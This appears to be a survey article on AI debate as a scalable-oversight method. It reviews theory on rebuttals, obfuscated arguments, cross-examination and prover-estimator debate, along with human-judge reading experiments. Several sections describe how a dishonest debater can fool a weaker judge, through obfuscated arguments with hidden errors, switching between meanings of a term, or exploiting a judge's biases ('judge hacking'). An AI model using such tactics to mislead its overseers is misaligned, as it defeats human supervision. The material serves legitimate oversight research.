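# Explicit rebuttal in AI debate: when it helps the judge, and whether models can learn to resolve arguments

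## How AI debate works and what counts as a rebuttal

Artificial intelligence (AI) debate is a method for supervising an AI system whose work is too hard for its supervisor to check directly. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, or one gives an answer and the other attacks it. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which debater is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and researchers have since tried it with human and machine judges, both to check answers and to train models.

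Most versions of AI debate let the debaters answer each other, but it is unclear whether they need to. A judge might do as well with two cases written separately, which would be simpler and take less compute. Studies that test this are hard to compare, partly because they use the word "rebuttal" for quite different speeches.

### Why a weaker judge has to supervise a stronger model

Supervisors need a debate only when they can't check an answer themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists mathematical proofs, software engineering and difficult medical diagnoses as work where people can no longer simply check an AI's output. This creates the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise systems reliably as they become more capable than their supervisors.

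*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a quantitative social science project. The agent makes dozens of choices, each with several defensible options. It must also follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find the finished work very difficult to judge directly.

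The difficulty also affects training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model.

Either way, the model learns to satisfy its judge. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and wrong answers as long as they look right.

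### The game and the uses of its verdict

In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, debate is a zero-sum game in which both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or the weather in February. This assumes that two strong opponents will steer towards the point that decides the answer. For the same reason, an AI debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters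 lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They support this claim with a formal argument from complexity theory, but they treat whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

A verdict can serve as a one-off check on an answer. Someone runs a debate about the answer and accepts or rejects it based on the verdict, without using the verdict to train the debaters.

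The verdict can also serve as a reward for training the debating model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have a judge model vote eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the debater who wrote the solution, that debater receives a reward of 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25. Over many debates, the model should come to prefer solutions that withstand criticism. Irving and colleagues note that the trained model can then answer questions without a debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) would instead continue the training while the system is in use, to keep it from becoming less honest over time.

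Debate can be used to check that a trained AI gives correct answers or to teach it to do so, and evidence for one use doesn't automatically carry over to the other. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* and complain that earlier work mostly addressed checking. Training also gives debaters a long time to discover what their judge gets wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call exploiting a judge's biases and errors "judge hacking".

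### Consultancy and the main design choices

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters need a condition without one. They usually use consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The judge questions a single model, the consultant, which argues for one answer. A random draw gives the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person cannot tell whether an expert is misleading them. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate.

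Consultancy is also close to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge. A real assistant normally defends the answer it reached itself, as the model does in open consultancy, the baseline Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Open consultancy is probably harder for debate to beat than consultancy with an assigned answer, because the consultant is never assigned a false answer to defend.

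Experimenters also need a judge who is in some way weaker than the debaters. Many use a hidden-text setting, in which the debaters can read a story or article and the judge sees only what they quote from it. Michael and colleagues took questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, at most 250 of them quoted. The judge could therefore see about 1.8% of an average story per round. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their debaters a tool that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly.

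In a visible-text setting, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is less capable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran visible-text debates on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, as well as hidden-text debates. Carro and colleagues also hid no text, and they picked debaters that outscore the judges on standard benchmarks. Quoting hidden text can give the judge a fact they couldn't otherwise see, but when the text is visible, a debater can only direct the judge's attention or explain.

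The order of speaking determines who can answer whom. With simultaneous turns, both debaters write at once and see only earlier rounds, so neither opening can respond to the other. With sequential turns, the second speaker sees the first speaker's case before replying and may also benefit from having the last word. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings and sequential turns after that.

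Debaters can choose their positions or have them assigned. Khan and colleagues assign each debater a different answer, which guarantees a disagreement and forces one debater to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues had imagined letting debaters choose freely, so both could defend the same answer. Other studies fall between these two approaches. In the "open debate" of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues have one model propose a solution and let a critic decide whether to agree.

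### Three speeches that share a name

Suppose two debaters are asked why a town closed its bridge, and both have the same inspection report. Ana says the flood was the cause, and quotes a line that the bridge closed the morning after the river burst its banks. Ben says the cause was structural damage, and quotes a line that engineers found cracks in the north pier. Neither has seen the other's case, so their arguments are independent, and the judge must notice without help that Ana's quotation gives the time of the closure but not the cause.

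Ben now reads Ana's case and gives a critique. He objects that her line shows only when the bridge closed, and that the closure order in the report mentions the cracks but not the river. In her reply to the critique, Ana says that, according to a later page, floodwater had washed away the gravel beneath the north pier, which made the pier crack. A judge would probably side with Ben after reading his critique, but with Ana after reading her reply. Both speeches are explicit refutations because each names something the opponent said and explains what is wrong with it.

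Two experimenters could both truthfully report that they tested debate without rebuttals, even though they removed different things. The first keeps Ana's and Ben's opening cases and drops everything after them, including Ben's critique and Ana's reply. In the second experimenter's debate, Ana proposes an answer and Ben speaks only as her critic, so his opening speech is already the critique. Keeping only the openings in that debate preserves the critique and removes everything after it, including Ana's reply.

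Published studies differ in this way. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) showed judges a pair of independent arguments, then suggested that debate might depend on counterarguments that point out flaws in the other side's case. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added such counterarguments but no replies to them.

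An independent argument can also contain a critique. One question in the follow-up asks for the main concern of an alien ship, and the wrong option is delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. In the opening argument for the correct option, the writer already objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer had not read the opposing argument, but knew the rival answer and so could attack it in advance.

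A reply to a critique is useful because critiques can be wrong. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge may find a critique as hard to evaluate as the original answer, and that a critique of the critique can then help. The 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues separates these stages more clearly than most, labeling a solution alone A, a solution with a critique AB, and a solution with a critique and the first debater's reply ABA.

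| Study | Comparison | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Independent arguments with quotations, against quotations alone | The independent arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Judgments before and after the critiques, and with no arguments at all | The critiques, or all argument |
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Carro and colleagues | Full debate against consultancy | The whole opposing side |
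| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds against one | Critiques and replies together |
| Elasky and colleagues | Full debate against openings only | Speeches after the critic's opening |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Training with A, AB or ABA | The critique, or the reply alone |

The most common comparison is between debate and consultancy, but it is the least informative about whether rebuttal helps the judge. Consultancy has no opponent, so it lacks both a second case and rebuttal. If judges do better in debate, either could be the reason.

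### Refutation that nobody has to speak

A debater who expects a rebuttal has a reason to be careful. Michael and colleagues argue that neither side can rely on a claim if its opponent can convince the judge that it is wrong, so training models to win should teach them not to make such claims. Similarly, Barnes and colleagues argue that if an opponent can direct the judge to the weak part of an argument, a dishonest debater must restrict itself to claims that stay plausible under scrutiny. That makes a false case harder to build. In the bridge dispute, Ana might not offer the date as a cause if she knew that Ben would read her case.

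A judge can also learn from a debater's failure to object. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a photograph that the judge can't see, in which each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice states the colour of a pixel and Bob doesn't use his one reveal to show that she is lying, he has in effect admitted that she is telling the truth. Barnes and colleagues have a similar rule that when debaters concede every objection and raise no others, the judge should assume there were no further obvious objections worth accepting. These inferences work only if the opponent had the chance to object and was able to find the flaw.

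This complicates experiments that remove rebuttals. Deleting the later speeches from a finished transcript doesn't undo the effect of the threat of rebuttal, because the debaters wrote their openings expecting an answer. Running a debate that the debaters know has only one round removes the threat as well. A model that has never trained on debate may not respond much to the threat under either design, since it has never been penalized for a claim that an opponent exposed. A finding that judges do as well without the later speeches therefore doesn't show that a model trained without them would argue as honestly. Elasky and colleagues test rebuttals only at the moment of judgment and explicitly set aside the value of rebuttals in training.

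### Disputes within one source and between sources

The bridge example is a single-source dispute because Ana and Ben accept the same report but disagree about what is in it or what follows from it. Each can quote selectively, but a judge with enough time could correct for that by reading the whole report.

Suppose instead that there are two reports. The town's engineer writes that the north pier was sound a week before the flood, and a railway company inspector writes that it had been cracked for years. Ana quotes the engineer and Ben quotes the inspector, both accurately, so a tool that verifies quotations would pass both. This is a conflicting-source dispute, in which each side can quote a source that contradicts the other side's. The judge has to decide which report to believe, perhaps by considering who examined the pier more closely or who stood to gain from blaming the flood.

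The literature on debate has no settled name for this second situation. Li and colleagues describe a similar case, in which some published papers support a claim and others do not. In their example, the claim counts as true if most of the papers both are correct and support it, and all parties accept that rule before the debate starts. Ana and Ben have no such rule, so they would also have to argue about which rule to use.

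## What theory says a reply adds

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In their model, each additional reply lets the same judge settle harder questions if the debaters play perfectly. Most later theory is about debaters who can't play perfectly, and their replies can help the judge much less, depending on how the argument is built.

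### From one argument to many turns

The model replaces the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and outputs "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough standard for feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

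Without debaters, H can settle the questions in the class P, such as whether a given number is prime. If one debater, Alice, submits an argument that nobody answers, H can settle any question in NP, the class in which every true "yes" has a short proof that H can check. For example, finding an exam timetable without clashes may be very hard, but H only has to check the one Alice submits, which is easy. If no such timetable exists, nothing she submits will pass. In symbols, the answer to a question q is "yes" when ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is an argument x that makes H accept q.

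Other claims are harder to prove in one speech. Suppose Alice claims that some 50-line program does the same job as an existing 500-line program, and submits one. H can run both programs on any single input but can't try every input. Bob can help by naming an input on which their outputs differ. If even a perfect opponent can't name one, Alice is right. The formula is now ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means "there is an argument x such that, for every reply y, H accepts". Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P.

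Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is one such problem. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The case for extra turns depends on these classes being different, as complexity theorists expect. If NP and PSPACE were equal, one unanswered argument would be enough for every question that a debate can settle.

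### Why one line of argument can stand for a million

Suppose a debate lasts six turns, starting with Alice, and the debater whose turn it is always has ten possible statements. That makes 10⁶, or a million, possible lines of argument, and the judge checks one.

Alice could try to do without Bob by writing a plan that answers every reply he might make after her opening. With ten possible replies on each of his three turns, the plan would contain 1,000 complete lines. If Bob is present, she answers only the replies he actually makes. A perfect Bob would steer the debate into a line that she loses if her opening were a losing one, so her win on one line is evidence that she could also win the others.

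Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes, and Barnes and colleagues give a case small enough to follow by hand. Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Asked how many lie in each half of the range, she says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and Bob picks the five. She splits it into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob picks the two. Soon she has to claim that a particular number, perhaps 9, is prime, and the judge can check that. For a range of about a million numbers, 20 halvings are enough, and the judge only has to add up the figures and test a single number.

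Bob's objections depend on where Alice put the false figure. If she had said four and five instead of five and four, he would have attacked the upper half. To write his side in advance, he would have had to cover every place where she might have lied.

### When a reply adds nothing, and what the proof needs

The same theory implies that many questions don't need a reply. If the judge can check the opening unaided, as with the exam timetable, Bob has nothing to add. If the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", always has a proof that the judge can check, two independent arguments are enough, because only the honest side can write a valid proof.

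Comparing two answers can also take the place of rebuttal. Irving and colleagues point out that if a judge can rank any two holiday destinations, Alice can win only by naming the best one, because otherwise Bob will name a better one. Bob doesn't have to hear her answer first, since he can name the best place he knows and the judge can rank the two. A reply is needed when what Bob should say depends on what Alice said, as with the input that exposes a fault in her program.

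The theorem holds only if both debaters play optimally, H judges the last step correctly, and the debate runs long enough to reach a step that H can judge. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound step because it conflicts with their beliefs. Judges may also end a debate too soon, as some human judges did in later experiments. In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, a judge who stops after the passport objection never hears about the expedited service. The theorem also assumes that H is fixed and known, but real debaters may have to learn an unknown judge's standards from its verdicts.

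A small experiment in the same paper paired strong debaters with a poor judge, a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge got 59.4% right when the pixels were random. In the debates, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, with a search program finding strong moves for both. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, but only to 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Committing to a claim evidently made lying harder. Because the baseline was random pixels, though, the result doesn't separate the value of replying from the value of choosing pixels well.

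### A listener with time for two arguments

Most real judges can't hear a polynomial number of turns. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked how a listener who can hear only two arguments should arrange them.

Their listener has to choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects bear on the choice, and each favours one side or the other, so there are 32 (2⁵) possible situations. The correct outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, but the listener doesn't. A debater can reveal an aspect that favours their own side but can't lie about it. The listener decides in advance which arguments will win, trying to make the outcome wrong in as few of the 32 situations as possible.

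| Who speaks | A best rule for the listener | Wrong outcomes out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater, with two arguments | The speaker wins by revealing two of aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters at once, with one argument each | Debater 2 wins only with an aspect next to debater 1's, counting 5 and 1 as neighbours | 5 |
| One after the other, with one argument each | Debater 2 wins only with an aspect that the rule accepts as an answer to debater 1's | 3 |

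The five errors for simultaneous speeches are an average, because the outcome is a coin toss in ten situations. Simultaneous speeches therefore do slightly worse here than a single speaker with no opponent, and a debate with a reply does best.

Under the best sequential rule, only aspect 2 answers aspect 1. Aspects 3 and 5 answer 2, aspect 4 answers 3, aspects 2 and 5 answer 4, and aspects 1 and 4 answer 5. These pairings let the listener infer from a reply which aspects debater 2 lacks, even though all five carry equal weight and none gives any information about another. Suppose debater 1 reveals aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3. Each has shown one aspect, but the listener knows that aspect 2 would have won, so debater 2 evidently doesn't have it. Debater 1 therefore has two aspects, and the probability that debater 1's side is right is 75%. If debater 2 had replied with aspect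 2, that probability would have been 20%.

The strength of a counterargument depends on the argument it answers, because the listener can infer that the debater had no better answer. The listener can infer this only if the second debater heard the first argument and could choose a reply to it.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who cites a decline in Bangkok. The students could reply with an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok is irrelevant to the claim. In a different group of 62 students, whose opponent cited Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels.

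Sequential debate has a small advantage in this model, and the advantage depends on a rule that no one would naturally use. If the listener instead requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region, the errors rise to seven, which is more than when the listener hears only one debater.

Debater 2 also can't explicitly refute debater 1 in this model, because whatever debater 1 reveals is true. Debater 2 can only respond by revealing another fact. Glazer and Rubinstein briefly describe a different game that allows refutation, and in that game the listener makes no errors. Debater 1 lists three aspects as favourable, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of them isn't. Debater 1 can safely list three aspects only if at least three really are favourable, because otherwise the list must include a false one. The listener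 has to verify only one aspect.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In that game, debater 2 always knows which item on the list is false, but in a long argument about a hard question, perhaps nobody knows where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates between people about physics problems, in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong, so the honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

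Factoring is a clear example. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that a huge number is composite even though neither could feasibly factor it. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the numbers up to its square root, leaving out 1, into 1,000 ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one range contains the smaller prime, and her other 999 assertions are true. Bob has to choose one range to dispute, and a random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If he chooses the right range, Alice divides it again, and he has to make another choice. A Bob with unlimited computation, like the one in Irving and colleagues' proof, would factor the number and know which range to dispute each time.

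Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work on a judge, but they give a more general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, builds on it, and repeats the process. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false sub-claims to support the wrong answer, without knowing which ones are false.

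Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped out one pair of honest arguments, each with around 30 steps and less than half of it written out. The two sides differed at the final steps by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

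This removes most of the benefit expected from the complexity argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. That is the class of questions a judge can settle by reading one proof and checking it using random choices, so it is close to NP, where the judge reads a single unanswered argument. They add that if there is enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their whole proofs and have a program check them, which would amount to judging two independent arguments.

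### Forcing a debater to commit

Barnes and colleagues had already strengthened replies to deal with a different problem, ambiguity. In one of their physics debates, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater switches between the two meanings depending on which step is challenged.

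Their solution is cross-examination. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would protect that step. If its answers consistently use one meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If they don't, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

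In theory, cross-examination extends the questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. This doesn't require any condition on how the argument is built, but it does require debaters with unlimited computing power and the same knowledge. Cross-examination therefore counters evasion, but it doesn't help Bob when Alice doesn't know where her own mistake is.

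*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead limits where a mistake can be by having the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument gets. For a long legal contract written by an AI, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences, while the other debater would read the rest and point out where the problem is.

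This approach doesn't need a stability condition either, but it requires longer arguments from the debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) compares it to requiring a programmer to document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. The debaters can no longer develop only the disputed line, as they did in the million-line example.

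### Replying with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps that economy, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one sub-claim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if his probabilities in the next round are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she predicted. The stakes rise each round, and in the last round human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

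In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,000 ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. This fits his view that the number is composite, and his probability is off by only 0.1% for almost every range. Alice would have to pick the range where he is badly wrong to earn much, but she can't find it either, so Bob wins without saying what is wrong with her argument.

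A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If she proves a true theorem in 1,000 steps, he can say that one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which, and again each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1%. Alice therefore needs an argument that can survive small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A proof in which all 1,000 steps must hold has a ρ of 1,000. A claim that needs the support of most studies, and has the support of two-thirds, has a ρ of only 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

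Alice's argument needs to be stable only if she is honest. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even when it is true, but a false argument still loses on average. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim correctly.

Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, but the bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The theorem also guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the debate. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, this is 1/4,096, so the difference in reward between honesty and lying may be too small to train on.

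The one attempt to train models this way didn't get far enough to test the theory. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but the limitations they list include simpler possible explanations, such as small models and sub-claims that had little to do with the original claim. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

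How much the protocol solves depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open how often that happens and whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, because the difficulty there was always to tell fragile but honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and anyone could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

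That objection seems right for long proofs and chains of physical reasoning, but less damaging for claims that rest on many separate observations. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues built around this protocol has the same gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as a key assumption in its summary of that work, and notes that the protocol works only for stable arguments.

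### Sampling instead of finding the flaw

Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. At the end, a person judges one simple claim.

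In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. With 99 papers, Alice might say that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one with a single random pick. If Alice had said 50 instead, one wrong paper would be enough to overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject such an argument as too sensitive. The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, is the same as ρ. It is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

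If the debate is d levels deep, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, checking the whole tree would mean judging nearly a million claims. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and its guarantee holds for every question instead of on average.

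To reply here, Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for such arguments can do substantially better if human judgment is the only way to learn whether a bottom-level claim is true. The number of judgments must grow in proportion to ρᵈ, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. This limit doesn't apply when Bob has some other way of knowing where the error is. If he has read the 66 papers and remembers which one Alice misreported, he can name it in a single reply.

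## Human judges and disputes about a single text

Between 2022 and 2023, a research group centred on New York University ran three experiments in which the people arguing had read a story and the judges hadn't. Arguments didn't help the judges in the first two, but debate did in the third. Rebuttal is an obvious possible explanation, because the debaters could answer each other most freely in the third experiment, but several other things also changed.

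### A test built on unread stories

All the questions came from the same reading test, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The question writers read each text in full and wrote four options per question.

To check that skimming wasn't enough, Pang and colleagues gave five people 40 seconds with the text and another five seconds to answer. Other readers answered without a time limit. About half of the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. When new readers answered the hard questions without a time limit, their majority vote matched the official answer 89.1% of the time, so we shouldn't expect even a perfect debate to reach 100%.

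Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, explained that reading time stands in for expertise in these experiments. The debater has spent the roughly 20 minutes it takes to read a story, and the judge hasn't. Each question has a known answer, so the experimenters can check the judge's answers. The questions all lead to disputes about a single text. Language models of the time handled long texts badly (the best one Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%), so the experimenters paid people to write the arguments.

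### Two independent arguments and 90 seconds

For the single-turn study of April 2022, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. A writer read the story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned $0.10 for each judge they persuaded of a correct answer and $0.50 for each judge they persuaded of a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

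The 194 judges had access to the whole story for 90 seconds. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with both sides' quotations and arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong option had passed two tests of plausibility. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments added. On the remaining questions, accuracy was also highest with quotations but no arguments.

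Lack of time probably doesn't explain this. Half of the judges' answers in the argument condition came within 57 seconds, and pilot runs with limits between 60 and 120 seconds produced similar accuracy, though two minutes may still be too short for careful reading. Superficial features of the arguments also influenced judges. They were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for every extra quotation. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

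One question shows how a reply might have helped. It asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. The correct answer is that he doesn't realise he would be a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line saying that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and presented this as indifference to prestige. An opponent could have objected that wanting a more tangible reward isn't humility, but the other writer discussed only the bar, so judges had to notice the problem themselves. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments hadn't helped because the writers worked independently.

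### Evidence that no single quotation carries

Bowman announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. Barnes and Christiano, who had run the physics debates at OpenAI, both commented. Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, although the debates might have to become quite complicated. He wrote that a failure would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning.

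Barnes was more doubtful about questions of interpretation. In earlier experiments with a short story, the debaters often couldn't explain why they thought a passage implied something. They relied partly on assumptions about what such a text might be saying and partly on its style and choice of words, but they couldn't identify which words had influenced them. Reasons like these are hard to refute because nobody can state them. Barnes guessed, however, that the new experiment had failed simply because the debates were too short.

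Barnes also described cases where the evidence is spread over many weak quotations. Suppose ten quotations favour answer A, and each multiplies the odds of A by 1.3. If the quotations are independent, they turn even odds into about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all ten repeat the same hint, the odds are only 1.3 to 1, or 57%. An honest debater therefore has to estimate how strongly each quotation supports the answer and persuade the judge that the quotations are independent.

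Explicit refutation can mislead the judge in such a case. If an opponent completely discredits one of the ten independent quotations, the probability falls only from 93% to 91%, even though the opponent has clearly won that exchange. The objection that all the passages repeat one hint would matter far more, but a judge who has seen only a few of them can hardly check it. An argument like this is stable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense, because small errors don't overturn it, but a short exchange of quotations is a poor way to present it.

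Bowman replied to another commenter that single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge. He expected a debate with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence it.

### One written reply

Parrish and colleagues tested the idea in the two-turn study of October 2022 by paying writers to attack the arguments from the single-turn study. Each writer could see both arguments but had to respond to one of them rather than just make a new case for the other answer.

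The judges read the quotations and had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. In the argument condition, they judged once after reading the original arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments. In the other condition, they also judged twice but read no arguments. Judges could abstain, but the bonuses at first made abstaining worthwhile only for a judge who was less than 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been more confident than expected.

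| Incentive and condition | Judgment | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive to abstain, no arguments | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak incentive to abstain, with arguments | After arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| | After counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, no arguments | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
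| | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong incentive to abstain, with arguments | After arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| | After counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

With the weak incentive, counter-arguments made almost no difference, and judges who read no arguments did slightly better. With the strong incentive, the share of correct answers rose by 4.1 points after the counter-arguments. It also rose by 3.4 points among judges who read no arguments, so nearly all of the gain probably came from a second look. Excluding abstentions, about 83% of both groups' second judgments were right under the strong incentive. Parrish and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the arguments or the counter-arguments.

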